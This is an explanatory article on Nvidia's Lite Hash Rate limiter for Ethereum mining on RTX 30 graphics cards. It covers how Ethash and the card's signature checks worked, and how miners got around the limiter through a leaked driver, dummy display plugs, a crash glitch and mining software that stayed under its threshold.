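# Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Mining Limiter and How It Was Defeated

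## Ethereum mining and Nvidia's decision to limit its gaming cards

Lite Hash Rate (LHR) was a limiter that Nvidia put into most of its GeForce RTX 30 graphics cards starting in February 2021. These cards were made for gaming, but owners could also use them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. When the limiter detected mining, it cut the card's mining speed by about half without affecting games. Nvidia said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers during a severe shortage. By May 2022, developers of mining software had restored full speed on most of the limited cards, and Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022.

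The limiter was hard to enforce because the cards were in the miners' own machines. Miners also had a strong incentive to bypass it, since doing so doubled their income from hardware they had already paid for.

### Mining and hash rate

A cryptocurrency needs a way for thousands of computers whose owners do not trust one another to agree on which payments have happened. Until September 2022, Ethereum did this with a guessing contest. Each miner gathered recent transactions into a block, then searched for a number, called a nonce, that would make the block valid. The test used a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. According to Ethereum's documentation, *Mining algorithms*, miners tried nonces by brute force until the hash fell below a threshold, which the network adjusted to keep blocks arriving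 at a regular pace. The first miner to find a valid nonce received a reward in new coins.

Hash rate is the number of nonces a machine tries per second, usually given in millions (MH/s) for graphics cards. According to Ethereum Homestead, an early guide to the network, a miner's expected revenue is proportional to their share of the network's hash rate. A card running at half speed therefore earns half the coins for the same purchase price.

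### Why Ethash suited graphics cards

Bitcoin miners also favoured graphics cards at first, but later switched to cheaper chips that can only mine. Ethereum's designers wanted to make such chips pointless, so their mining algorithm, Ethash, requires reading a lot from memory for each guess. A custom chip cannot do this much better than an ordinary graphics card.

*ethereum.ethash*, the Ethereum Foundation's code specification of the algorithm, describes how a miner's machine tests a nonce. The machine first builds a large table of pseudorandom data, called the dataset. It then hashes the nonce together with the block's header, and the result determines where in the dataset to read first. The machine reads 128 bytes there and mixes them into a running value, which determines the next place to read. After 64 such reads, it computes a final hash and compares it with the threshold. Testing one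 nonce therefore requires reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes from places scattered across the dataset.

The dataset, which miners call the DAG, began at 1 GiB and grew by about 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks, or roughly every five days. Each time, the miner had to generate a completely new one. According to Kryptex's *DAG size calculator*, the dataset passed 4 GB at block 11,550,000. Cards with less memory than that could no longer mine Ethereum. The desktop RTX 30 cards that Nvidia limited all had at least 8 GB.

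A computer can do without the table by calculating any piece of the dataset from a much smaller cache, which started at 16 MiB. Other computers on the network check a miner's answer this way. But each 64-byte item takes 256 cache lookups and a guess needs 128 items, so each guess takes 32,768 lookups instead of 64 reads. That is fast enough for checking one answer but far too slow for trying tens of millions of nonces every second.

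Because each read depends on the result of the one before, most of the time taken by a single guess is spent waiting for memory. The solution is to work on many guesses at once. The chipmaker Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, for example, starts the first read for a whole batch of guesses, then the second, and so on. Graphics cards suit this work because they have thousands of small processing cores and very fast memory beside the chip. Once enough guesses are in progress, only memory speed limits the hash rate, and dividing that speed by the 8,192 bytes read per guess gives the maximum. A questioner on Bitcoin Stack Exchange did the reverse calculation for an older Nvidia card, the GTX 1070, and found that 30 MH/s implies reading about 246 GB per second.

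The same arithmetic fits the RTX 30 cards well. The RTX 3060 Ti can read 448 GB per second, for a ceiling of about 55 MH/s, and Sandhu (2021), in *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Gaming OC 12GB*, measured 51. The RTX 3070 has about a fifth more cores than the 3060 Ti and exactly the same memory speed. Miners got nothing for the extra cores: Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* puts both cards at about 60 MH/s after tuning. (Tuning includes running the memory faster than its rated speed, which is how the figure gets past 55.)

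This dependence on memory also gave Nvidia a pattern to look for when detecting mining. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, Smith (2021) noted that Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random reads at the limit of the card's memory speed, which makes it easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing work. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything other than Ethereum mining.

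### The shortage

The first RTX 30 cards went on sale in September 2020, during a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. They sold out immediately, and some buyers used bots to get stock for resale. Meanwhile, the price of Ethereum rose from about $240 to a peak of $4,000 in May 2021, according to the market analyst Peddie in *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* (an AIB, or add-in board, is a graphics card). Miners' total revenue reached a record in April 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). On eBay, graphics cards sold for about twice their retail price.

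The miners' share of responsibility for this is harder to measure than gamers tended to assume. Peddie estimated that about 25% of the midrange and high-end cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021 went to miners and speculators, some 700,000 cards worth about $500 million. Peddie gets this figure indirectly, by tracking the ratio of graphics cards to PCs sold and attributing any excess over the long-run trend to mining, because dedicated miners buy cards without buying PCs. A rush of gamers putting new cards into old PCs would raise the ratio in much the same way. The estimate also includes people who bought cards to resell on eBay and leaves out gamers who mined overnight. Peddie conceded that the model was less precise than it had been in 2017. Even if the estimate is right, three quarters of the cards went to other buyers. Peddie also reported that the prices of some components had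 risen by as much as 70% since the start of the year, which a limiter could not change.

### The announcement of February 2021

On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and reduce the hash rate by around 50%. The card went on sale a week later at a list price of $329. Nvidia also announced a separate product for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These cards had no display outputs, which improved airflow and let miners pack them more densely, and they ran at a lower peak voltage and frequency to save power. Nvidia said their chips did not meet the specification for a GeForce card, so selling them would not reduce the supply of GeForce cards for gamers.

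Nvidia also had a commercial reason to separate the two groups of customers. When an earlier mining boom collapsed in 2018, miners sold their used cards, which then competed with Nvidia's new ones. CMP cards sold for more than gaming cards, as Smith pointed out, and gamers would have no use for them second-hand. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics cards, regarded miners as customers too and did not separate them from gamers.

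Nvidia also promised PC Gamer that it was "not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold" (*Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a graphics card's main chip. The magazine had assumed that the new driver would slow every RTX 30 card that ran it. It thought the promise was fair, since some people had bought their cards to mine, and it suspected that slowing those cards might have had legal consequences. The promise was also a large concession, because every RTX 3080 already in a mining farm could keep mining at full speed, whatever driver its owner installed.

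Nvidia first said that the limiter software "cannot be hacked". In a fuller statement, printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company claimed only that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver, because a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the firmware. A driver is the software through which the operating system runs the graphics card, and owners can normally install whichever version they like. Firmware, also called VBIOS on a graphics card, is software stored on the card that starts it and runs its internal controllers. Such arrangements rely on signature checks. The manufacturer signs its software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key, so it runs only software that the manufacturer has approved and nobody has altered since.

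On launch day, the limiter worked as Nvidia had said it would. Sandhu measured 22 MH/s on an RTX 3060. Each guess reads 8,192 bytes, so the card was reading about 180 GB per second, half of the 360 GB per second its memory can deliver.

### The extension of May 2021

The limiter's first version lasted less than a month before Nvidia itself released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia responded by changing the cards. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s would work only with driver 466.27 or later, which prevented them from using the faulty older driver, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. The revised cards had a new device ID, which drivers use to recognise a card, but Nvidia put no new label on the box. The original RTX 3060 would start mining at about 40 MH/s and then drop to its limit, whereas the revised one stayed at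 about 21 MH/s from the start, in a leaked test described in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RTX 3080 Ti*.

On 18 May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia would also add the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, starting with shipments in late May. These models had been sold without the limiter for months, so Nvidia's partners would mark the limited versions "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box and in shop listings. The change again did not affect cards that customers had already bought.

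Nvidia also left some new cards unlimited. Smith wrote that it did not limit the RTX 3090 because the $1,500 card earned too little for its price to be popular with miners. Nvidia also told James that it had no plans at that point for limited versions of the three older models in its own-brand Founders Edition line, according to *There will be no anti-mining LHR versions of existing Nvidia Founders Edition*.

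Miners and journalists later numbered the generations of the limiter v1, v2 and v3. The boxes had at most "LHR" on them, so a buyer had to work out the generation from the model and the date. The speeds in the table are the approximate figures that Tom's Hardware gives for tuned cards without the limit. The v3 figures are 90% of full speed, the most that miners could get when the list appeared.

| Generation | Cards | On sale from | Speed without the limit (MH/s) |
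|---|---|---|---|
| LHR v1 | First RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | 50 |
| LHR v2 | Revised RTX 3060 | Mid-May 2021 | 50 |
| LHR v2 | RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 10GB with the LHR label | Late May 2021 | 60, 60 and 98 |
| LHR v2 | RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti | 3 and 10 June 2021 | 120 and 81 |
| LHR v3 | RTX 3080 12GB and RTX 3050 | 11 and 27 January 2022 | 104 and 30 (at 90%) |
| No limiter | RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti; RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 made before the change; Founders Editions of those three, as of Nvidia's May 2021 plans | September 2020 onwards | As above for the same models; 120 to 130 for the RTX 3090, by Peddie's figures |

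### From the first limiter to its removal

Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. Since then, people who lock up a deposit of the currency have validated its blocks, so hash rate no longer matters on Ethereum. Four weeks later Nvidia released driver 522.25, and owners of limited cards noticed that they were mining other coins faster. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the driver on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, and saw an RTX 3080 Ti go from 75 to over 103 MH/s. The release notes did not mention the change. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted it as a last attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's reading is more plausible, since mining by then lost money even at full speed, leaving few miners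 to sell to.

The main dates are these:

- 18 February 2021: Nvidia announces the limiter and the CMP cards.
- 25 February 2021: The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the first version.
- 15 March 2021: Word spreads that an Nvidia developer driver lifts the limit, as bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reported a day later.
- 29 April 2021: Nvidia releases driver 466.27, the minimum for revised RTX 3060 cards.
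- 18 May 2021: Nvidia extends the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards.
- August 2021: The mining program NBMiner gets limited cards to about 70% of full speed, in tests reported by Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Tested In Ethereum Mining*.
- January 2022: The RTX 3080 12GB and RTX 3050 go on sale with the third version.
- February 2022: Intruders steal internal data from Nvidia.
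- Early May 2022: The mining company NiceHash restores full speed on every limited card except those two, according to Notebookcheck.
- 15 September 2022: The Merge ends Ethereum mining.
- 12 October 2022: Nvidia releases driver 522.25, which no longer contains the limiter.

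## The signature checks behind the limiter and the failure of its first version

Nvidia based its claim that miners could not remove the limiter on a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware, but did not explain how the handshake worked. Nvidia spokesperson Bryan Del Rizzo made the same claim in a tweet answering a question from Smith, and wrote that the limit was "not just a driver thing". Tom's Hardware printed the tweet in *Nvidia* (2021). KitGuru reported that the limit would also apply under Linux.

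Tom's Hardware expected any attack to go mainly through the firmware and to be hard. Nvidia had encrypted its firmware since the generation before the RTX 30 cards. Owners could replace it with another card's firmware, but they could not read it out, change it and load it back. An attacker would therefore have to write new firmware from scratch or wait for a card maker to leak an unlimited version, and would then need a matching driver. Tom's Hardware thought it would be too late to matter by the time anyone managed that.

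The limiter's first version failed 18 days after the RTX 3060 launched. A validly signed driver from Nvidia lifted the limit, and miners did not have to modify the firmware.

### How a card checks its software at start-up

The best public description of these checks is in the documentation of nova-core, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards. In *Documentation*, the Nvidia engineer Fernandes (2025) compiled the page on the card's internal controllers from public documents and the code of existing open-source drivers. The documentation covers Ampere, the chip generation in the RTX 30 cards, and mainly uses the RTX 3080's chip as its example. The RTX 3060 has a smaller chip from the same family. The start-up sequence below comes from these pages, but the limiter's place in it is inferred because none of them deals with the limiter.

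Besides the thousands of cores that draw images or mine, an Nvidia chip contains several small processors that manage it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, these processors handle secure firmware, start-up and power management. The three relevant here are the power management unit (PMU), the security engine (SEC2) and the GPU system processor (GSP). Their code runs at one of three trust levels. "Heavy-secure" code can reach almost everything on the chip, while "light-secure" and "non-secure" code can reach less.

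A card of this generation starts in roughly this order:

1. After a reset, code in the chip's read-only memory, the boot ROM, starts the controllers using the firmware stored on the card. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* lists what that firmware contains, including a program called FWSEC.
2. The chip's hardware verifies FWSEC's signature, and the GSP runs it at the heavy-secure level.
3. FWSEC verifies the code for other controllers and loads it, as the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes.
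4. One of these programs, devinit, runs on the PMU at the light-secure level. It sets the memory timings and the clocks, switches on power in the right order and handles thermal management, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)*. Most of the chip is unusable until this has finished.
5. FWSEC signals that basic start-up is complete. Only then can the driver on the computer go on with its own part.
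6. The driver has FWSEC fence off a region of the card's memory for power-management data, which only heavy-secure code can access.
7. The driver passes a program called Booter to SEC2. The boot ROM verifies it, SEC2 runs it at the heavy-secure level, and Booter then verifies and starts the main run-time firmware on the GSP.

The last two steps describe nova-core, and Nvidia's Windows driver of 2021 may have done them differently. Every check depends on the boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite because it is part of the chip. The boot ROM verifies the heavy-secure code, which verifies everything below it. To run altered code on one of these controllers, an attacker needs either Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in code that Nvidia has already signed. The signatures on FWSEC are 384 bytes long and use RSA, a standard signature method, with 3,072-bit keys, and nobody has a practical way to forge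 them.

This chain covers only the code that runs on the card. The driver runs on the computer's main processor, which the owner controls. Anyone can edit and recompile the Nova-core driver, for example, and the card will still start as long as the firmware that the driver hands over carries Nvidia's signature. A card therefore cannot verify the driver the way it verifies its own firmware. If the handshake did stop people from altering the driver, it probably relied on signed code that the driver delivers to the card, perhaps together with Windows' own check of driver signatures.

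Smith later made an educated guess at how the three parts worked together. The chip would reject firmware below a certain version, the firmware would reject drivers below a certain version, and the driver would enforce the limit, or at least help to. Game consoles use a similar arrangement, and Nvidia had experience with one because it made the chip in the Nintendo Switch. If Smith was right, the first two checks were meant to ensure that the card was running a genuine Nvidia driver, and the limit depended on what was in that driver.

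### What a signature proves

The manufacturer signs a hash of the software, so the signature check fails if anyone has changed even one bit. A successful check shows that someone with the manufacturer's key signed exactly that software.

A valid signature shows that Nvidia signed the code, but not what the code does. Drivers with and without a working limiter both pass the check if Nvidia has signed them. The signature also doesn't show whether Nvidia meant to release the code or has since replaced it with a better version. To determine that, the card needs further rules, such as an expiry date, a minimum version number or a list of withdrawn releases. To confirm that the limiter is running, something on the card has to test for the limiter itself.

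The gap matters more for a limiter than for most uses of signatures. A manufacturer normally signs code to keep out other people's software, and any genuine release is acceptable. With the limiter, Nvidia also had to keep out some of its own software. Its engineers had reasons to run cards without the limit while developing drivers, so code without the limit existed inside the company from the start. Only Nvidia's release process, not the cryptography, could keep that code from miners.

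### Driver 470.05

In the first weeks after the launch, several reports claimed that miners had unlocked the RTX 3060. Tyson (2021) writes in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* that some of these miners were in fact mining Ravencoin, a currency the limiter did not affect. Then on 15 March the Japanese site PC Watch confirmed a method that worked on Ethereum, but did not disclose it.

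English-language accounts of what PC Watch had found contradict each other. Tyson described a combination of a test driver and special firmware, and bit-tech wrote that both the driver and the firmware needed modifying. But in the translation quoted in XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, PC Watch wrote that the method required modifying neither. The second version fits what other testers found within hours. The German site Hardwareluxx first tried driver 470.05 with special firmware and got 35 MH/s. It then restored the original firmware and got 41 MH/s, so the special firmware had only slowed the card down. ComputerBase, another German site, also found that the driver alone was enough, as quoted in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*.

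Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. On one test system, changing only the driver raised the mining speed from just under 22 MH/s to just under 42. The card's rated memory speed allows at most about 44 MH/s, so the limiter had almost no effect on this machine after the change. Overclocking the memory raised the speed to 50.2 MH/s.

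Nvidia had made driver 470.05 for software developers and members of Windows Insider, Microsoft's programme for people who test early versions of Windows. Its main new feature let programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its cards, inside the version of Linux that runs within Windows. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver lacked the complete throttling code. Cards accepted it because it was a legitimate, signed Nvidia driver.

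Nvidia's own explanation was slightly different. It told journalists that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations". If the driver was missing throttling code, as in Smith's account, the limiter was at least partly in the driver. If the driver instead contained code that switched the limiter off, as Nvidia said, the limiter might have been elsewhere, in firmware that follows the driver's instructions.

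TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) concluded that the limiter was "purely driver based" after all, and suggested that the developers had forgotten to add it to a parallel branch of the driver's source code. That suggestion is plausible, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Changing the driver was enough to lift the limit, so nothing on the card was enforcing it independently. But the firmware could still have slowed mining on the driver's command. Drivers also supply some of the card's firmware, as in the last step of the start-up sequence, so installing a new driver may also change what runs on the card.

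The handshake probably worked as designed with driver 470.05, since the driver and the card were both genuine and every signature was valid. Reporters also took the episode as proof that the handshake did not work. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted* suggested that the driver had somehow broken it, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* questioned how thorough it could have been. Nvidia had told PC Gamer that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver, and this was still true after 470.05, because Nvidia itself had removed it.

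Nvidia took the driver off its website, but copies were already circulating. Notebookcheck found copies uploaded in several places, and HotHardware found working links with a simple search. The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners on Windows to be able to use it indefinitely. Improvements in newer drivers, such as better support for new games, gave miners no reason to update, because a mining rig does the same calculation all day.

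A reader asked under Smith's article why miners had not simply installed an older driver from the beginning. Smith replied that until then every driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit, and that Nvidia had now made a mistake it could never undo. This had been the advantage of starting with a new model. There was no unlimited past version to return to, and one release was enough to create one. (Nvidia could still change cards it had not yet made, and from May 2021 new RTX 3060s refused the driver.)

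### The connection and display checks

The driver restored full speed only "in some configurations" because two other checks in it still worked. One tested the width of the card's connection to the motherboard, and the other tested whether a display was attached.

Graphics cards communicate with the motherboard over PCI Express (PCIe), a connection made up of parallel lanes. A gaming PC normally gives its card 16 lanes, but a miner can manage with one, because the dataset stays in the card's own memory and little data passes between the card and the computer. Mining rigs therefore often connect many cards to one cheap motherboard through single-lane adapters, or risers. Under 470.05, a card needed at least eight lanes to mine without the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Fool Nvidia's Anti-Mining Limiter With $6 HDMI Dummy Plug*. It also needed a monitor on one of its outputs,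 which cards in mining rigs generally lack. If a card had no display, or was a secondary card in the machine, it started mining normally but the limit returned after a few minutes, as Notebookcheck reported from Hardwareluxx's tests.

bit-tech wondered whether Nvidia had done this on purpose, to let people with a single card mine while holding back dedicated rigs. The result did look like a reasonable compromise. But Nvidia called the release inadvertent and withdrew the driver, and its ordinary drivers limited single cards too. A likelier explanation is that the limiter had several layers and the developer driver lacked only some of them. Smith called this "defense in depth", the practice of stacking up independent protections so that one failure does not defeat them all.

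An HDMI dummy plug defeated the display check after a few days. The plug is a small connector that identifies itself to a computer as a monitor, and the driver could not distinguish it from a real one. People normally use one to run a computer without a screen, and in March 2021 it cost $5.99 on Amazon. HotHardware's *Simple GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Crypto Limiter Bypass Discovered* reports that an RTX 3060 installed as the second card in a PC dropped from nearly 50 MH/s to 22 without a plug and returned to about 50 with one.

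The connection check was harder to get around because no cheap adapter can provide lanes that the motherboard does not have, so miners met the requirement instead. A user of the Korean forum Quasar Zone put four RTX 3060s into an old gaming motherboard with four full-length slots and a long-outdated two-core Pentium processor. Another user then built a rig with seven cards, which Tom's Hardware reported a little over a month after Nvidia had announced the limiter. This rig used full-width extension cables so that the cards could hang on a rack with room to cool. The main difficulty was finding a suitable motherboard with seven slots, and most of these were older workstation models.

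| Set-up | Speed (MH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One card, standard driver | 21.7 | Tyson |
| One card, 470.05 and special firmware | 35 | Tyson |
| One card, 470.05 and standard firmware | 41 | Tyson |
| One card, 470.05, memory above its rated speed | 50.2 | Legit Reviews |
| Second card in a PC, 470.05, no display | 22 | HotHardware |
| Second card in a PC, 470.05, dummy plug | About 50 | HotHardware |
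| Four cards, 470.05, dummy plugs | 192 (48 each) | Tom's Hardware |
| Seven cards, 470.05, dummy plugs | 337 (48 each) | Tom's Hardware |

The seven-card rig drew about 1,020 watts from the wall. With the limit in place, its owner would have needed 16 cards to reach the same speed.

Both checks detected features of a typical mining rig, which its owner could change, rather than mining itself. Getting around them cost a little more, because each card needed a few dollars' worth of plugs and the motherboard needed wide slots instead of many narrow ones. This was trivial for a hobbyist with two or three cards, but it meant rebuilding every machine for someone running hundreds of cards on single-lane risers.

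Most larger operations also could not use 470.05, because they ran Linux and it existed only for Windows. Linux miners later got a partial substitute in version 1.29 of the mining program lolMiner. It reached about three quarters of full speed on several cards at once, including cards on risers, but only with certain older drivers. Smith's judgement at the end of April that the limiter had "largely held up" is fair for Linux farms but too generous for Windows, where anyone willing to buy plugs and the right motherboard could already run every card at full speed.

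### A crash that lifted the limit

Some first-version cards also returned to full mining speed when they malfunctioned. Miners called this the "fan glitch", after its most visible symptom. A miner with an RTX 3060 described a typical case in *Rtx 3060 (lhr1) random unlocked in lolminer1.35*, a post on the forum of the mining-software company Hiveon. The memory of one card in the rig crashed and the mining program restarted, after which that card mined at its full rate. Its fan ran at full speed, but the monitoring software showed 0% in one place and an error in another.

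The fault was common enough that lolMiner's developer added automatic detection of it in version 1.32a. According to lolMiner's *Nvidia LHR and Kernel Mode*, the card usually crashed once when the fault occurred, and the mining software then restarted. After that, lolMiner would treat the affected card as unlimited and keep using its partial bypass on the others. Some miners learned to trigger the fault deliberately, with mixed success. In the Hiveon forum thread *3060*, one of them complained that the card's clock speeds could no longer be changed afterwards. Another understood that the method worked only on older cards, because newer ones would not run with the old driver it needed.

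Engineers distinguish between systems that fail open and systems that fail closed. The electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, releasing when the power goes out so that people can leave, while the lock on a vault should fail closed and stay shut. The right choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. In the fan glitch, one crash produced both kinds of result. The fan went to full speed, presumably by design, since a card without cooling can destroy itself, but the limiter stopped restricting mining.

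Driver 470.05 had revealed the same weakness. When the throttling code was incomplete, the card ran at full speed. A limiter that failed closed would have kept the card slow until a check confirmed that the throttling code was present and running. Nvidia's mistake would then have left developers with slow cards, and the company could have fixed it in the next release.

Failing closed would have been awkward for a gaming card, though. Nvidia had promised that the limiter would not affect games, and it slows the card only when it detects mining. If the detector has crashed, the card cannot distinguish a game from Ethash, and slowing everything down would penalise gamers for a fault they didn't cause. Nvidia could instead have made the card stop working until the next restart. That would have closed this gap, and a gamer would have lost a few minutes after a crash that had probably ended the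 game anyway.

The glitch also suggests where the limiter ran. The fan readings, control over the clocks, and the limit all failed together. On these cards the PMU normally runs the start-up code that sets the clocks and handles thermal management. The simplest explanation is that the limiter also depended on the PMU and stopped working when the PMU's code crashed. This would fit Nvidia's statement that the limit was more than a driver setting.

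But the same symptoms could appear if the limiter ran in the driver and acted through the controller. Once the connection between the two had failed, the driver could no longer read the fan, change the clocks or slow the card, even if it had detected mining. Which of these happened cannot be determined from miners' forum posts. In either case, the driver needed a working controller on the card to impose the limit, and the card kept mining without one.

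## How the limiter recognised mining and how miners stayed under its threshold

Nvidia never explained how the limiter recognised Ethereum mining, and its announcement mentioned only "specific attributes" of the algorithm. According to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter would act only on Ethash and similar algorithms. Nvidia told the magazine that it had singled out Ether, Ethereum's currency, largely because no coin mineable on graphics cards had a higher yield.

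The rest of the evidence comes from miners and journalists who ran mining programs on limited cards and observed how the speed changed. These tests revealed enough to get around part of the limit. From August 2021, several mining programs ran limited cards at about 70% of full speed by keeping the card's activity just below the level that triggered the limiter. The programs did not alter the driver or the firmware, so the signature checks did not block them.

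### One target among many coins

On 10 March 2021, five days before news of driver 470.05 spread, an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of RTX 3060 cards mining at 45 MH/s each. Within hours, gaming and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. According to TweakTown's *No, GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining hash rate limiter wasn't bypassed*, the machine in the screenshot had eight cards mining at a combined 362 MH/s.

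The cards were in fact mining Conflux, a different cryptocurrency, as The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) explained two days later. None of the Chinese miners and pool operators The Block spoke to had seen a working bypass. The Twitter account posted a second chart showing the cards mining Ethereum at the limited speed of 25 MH/s.

The mistake was easy to make because an RTX 3060 happens to make about as many Conflux guesses per second as it would Ethereum guesses without the limit. Speeds on different mining algorithms are not comparable, since each algorithm has its own kind of guess.

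The screenshot did show how narrow the limiter's target was. Anyone with a limited card could mine Conflux or Ravencoin at full speed without bypassing anything. Nvidia could leave those coins unrestricted as long as Ethereum paid better, and a narrow detector was also less likely to slow down a game or a scientific program by mistake. The smaller coins could not have supported many Ethereum miners anyway, because each new miner reduces everyone else's share of the rewards.

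### How the lock behaved

Miners called the limited state the lock, and it usually took a few minutes to appear. 2Miners (2021), a mining pool (a service through which miners combine their work and divide the rewards), tested two RTX 3080 Ti cards in one machine with the mining program PhoenixMiner. Each card started at about 116 MH/s and settled at about 64 MH/s after two minutes, a drop of 45%. HardwareSfera reported that an RTX 3060 tested before its release also slowed after a couple of minutes, to between 24 and 26 MH/s.

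The delay suggests that the limiter measured the card's activity for a while before acting. The revised RTX 3060 showed no delay in the leaked test that TechPowerUp described. Either Nvidia had shortened the delay on that model, or an earlier run had already locked the card.

The limiter's lock sometimes outlasted the mining that triggered it, so an earlier run could slow a later one. The owner of a first-version RTX 3060 reported on a miners' forum that after Ethereum triggered the lock, the card also mined another coin, Ergo, at half speed until the next restart. If the owner mined Ergo first after a restart, the card ran at full speed.

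Later mining programs cleared the lock by briefly pausing mining. The *LHR guide* for the program T-Rex gives a pause of 20 seconds after each lock, and another program, GMiner, paused for 30 seconds in 2Miners' tests. One user of a third program, NBMiner, complained that it resumed too early and immediately triggered the lock again.

A locked card also used its memory less. In 2Miners' tests with lolMiner, the memory controller, which handles reads and writes, was at 66% load on a locked card mining at 63 MH/s. When 2Miners raised the memory's clock speed, the hash rate rose to 65 MH/s but the load stayed at 66%, so the limiter seems to have held the card to a proportion of what its memory could do rather than to a fixed number of guesses per second. The load is only a rough guide, though, because two thirds of 116 MH/s would be 77, and the locked card reached only 63.

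In one of these tests, the lock appeared during the roughly three and a half seconds lolMiner took to generate the dataset. The limiter may have recognised this work too, since it also involves many scattered reads. But 2Miners had been running one mining test after another, so this may have been another lock left over from an earlier test.

### Running at 70% of full speed

In March 2021, Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert formerly with the mining company Core Scientific, told The Block that anyone bypassing the limiter would need Nvidia's private key. Miners did not need the key to stay below the limiter's threshold.

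On 15 August 2021, NebuTech released *NBMiner v39.0*, the first program to stay under the limiter's threshold on the newer limited cards. lolMiner had already done something similar on the first RTX 3060s. NBMiner users set the percentage of full speed the program aimed for, with a default of 68. According to the release notes, a higher value gave more speed but also a greater chance of a lock, which would leave the card much slower. The method worked on Windows and Linux, except with Windows driver 471.11.

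The first tests came within a day. Klotz (2021), in *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, reported that a limited RTX 3060 Ti rose from 30 to 40.5 MH/s, almost exactly the 68% of full speed (about 60 MH/s) that NBMiner aimed for. For an RTX 3080 Ti, 2Miners' *How to Fully Unlock Nvidia LHR Graphics Cards with NBMiner* (2022) gives 77 to 78 MH/s with this version, or 67% of full speed.

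UNIKO's Hardware reported that the Hong Kong site HKEPC raised its RTX 3080 Ti from 55 to 72 MH/s by setting NBMiner to 69%, but that at 70% the limiter detected the mining and slowed the card.

GMiner and lolMiner added partial bypasses in September 2021, and T-Rex also added one. The developers had a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, since they took a fee from what their users mined. T-Rex's fee was 1% for Ethereum, and its developers scrambled its code to hinder reverse engineering, according to its documentation.

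NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.3* introduced a low-power mode in which the card's power consumption rose and fell in cycles, which suggests that it mined in short bursts with rests between them. GMiner's memory load and power consumption also jumped up and down in 2Miners' tests. NBMiner's original mode ran more smoothly, so miners probably had more than one way to stay below the threshold.

Early versions could still trigger the limiter, which left a card slower than if it had done nothing to avoid it. With GMiner 2.67, 2Miners' RTX 3080 Ti cards ran at about 78 MH/s for three hours, and then one of them locked and fell to 43. Without the bypass it would have stayed at 64. If GMiner was resting the card for a third of the time and continued to do so after the lock, that would explain the drop, since two thirds of 64 is about 43. Two hours at 43 MH/s were enough to cancel the gain from the first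 three hours. 2Miners tried more cautious settings, at about 74 MH/s, but one card or the other still locked after 24 to 36 hours.

Mining machines run unattended, so the programs had to deal with locks by themselves. GMiner did this from version 2.68, released on 15 September 2021, and NBMiner from NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.2*. The later programs worked in roughly the same way:

1. The program starts mining at a chosen percentage of full speed.
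2. It monitors the hash rate and treats a sudden fall as a lock.
3. It stops mining on that card for 20 or 30 seconds, until the lock clears.
4. It resumes, at a slightly lower percentage if locks have been coming too often.
5. In some versions, it raises the percentage again after a period without locks.

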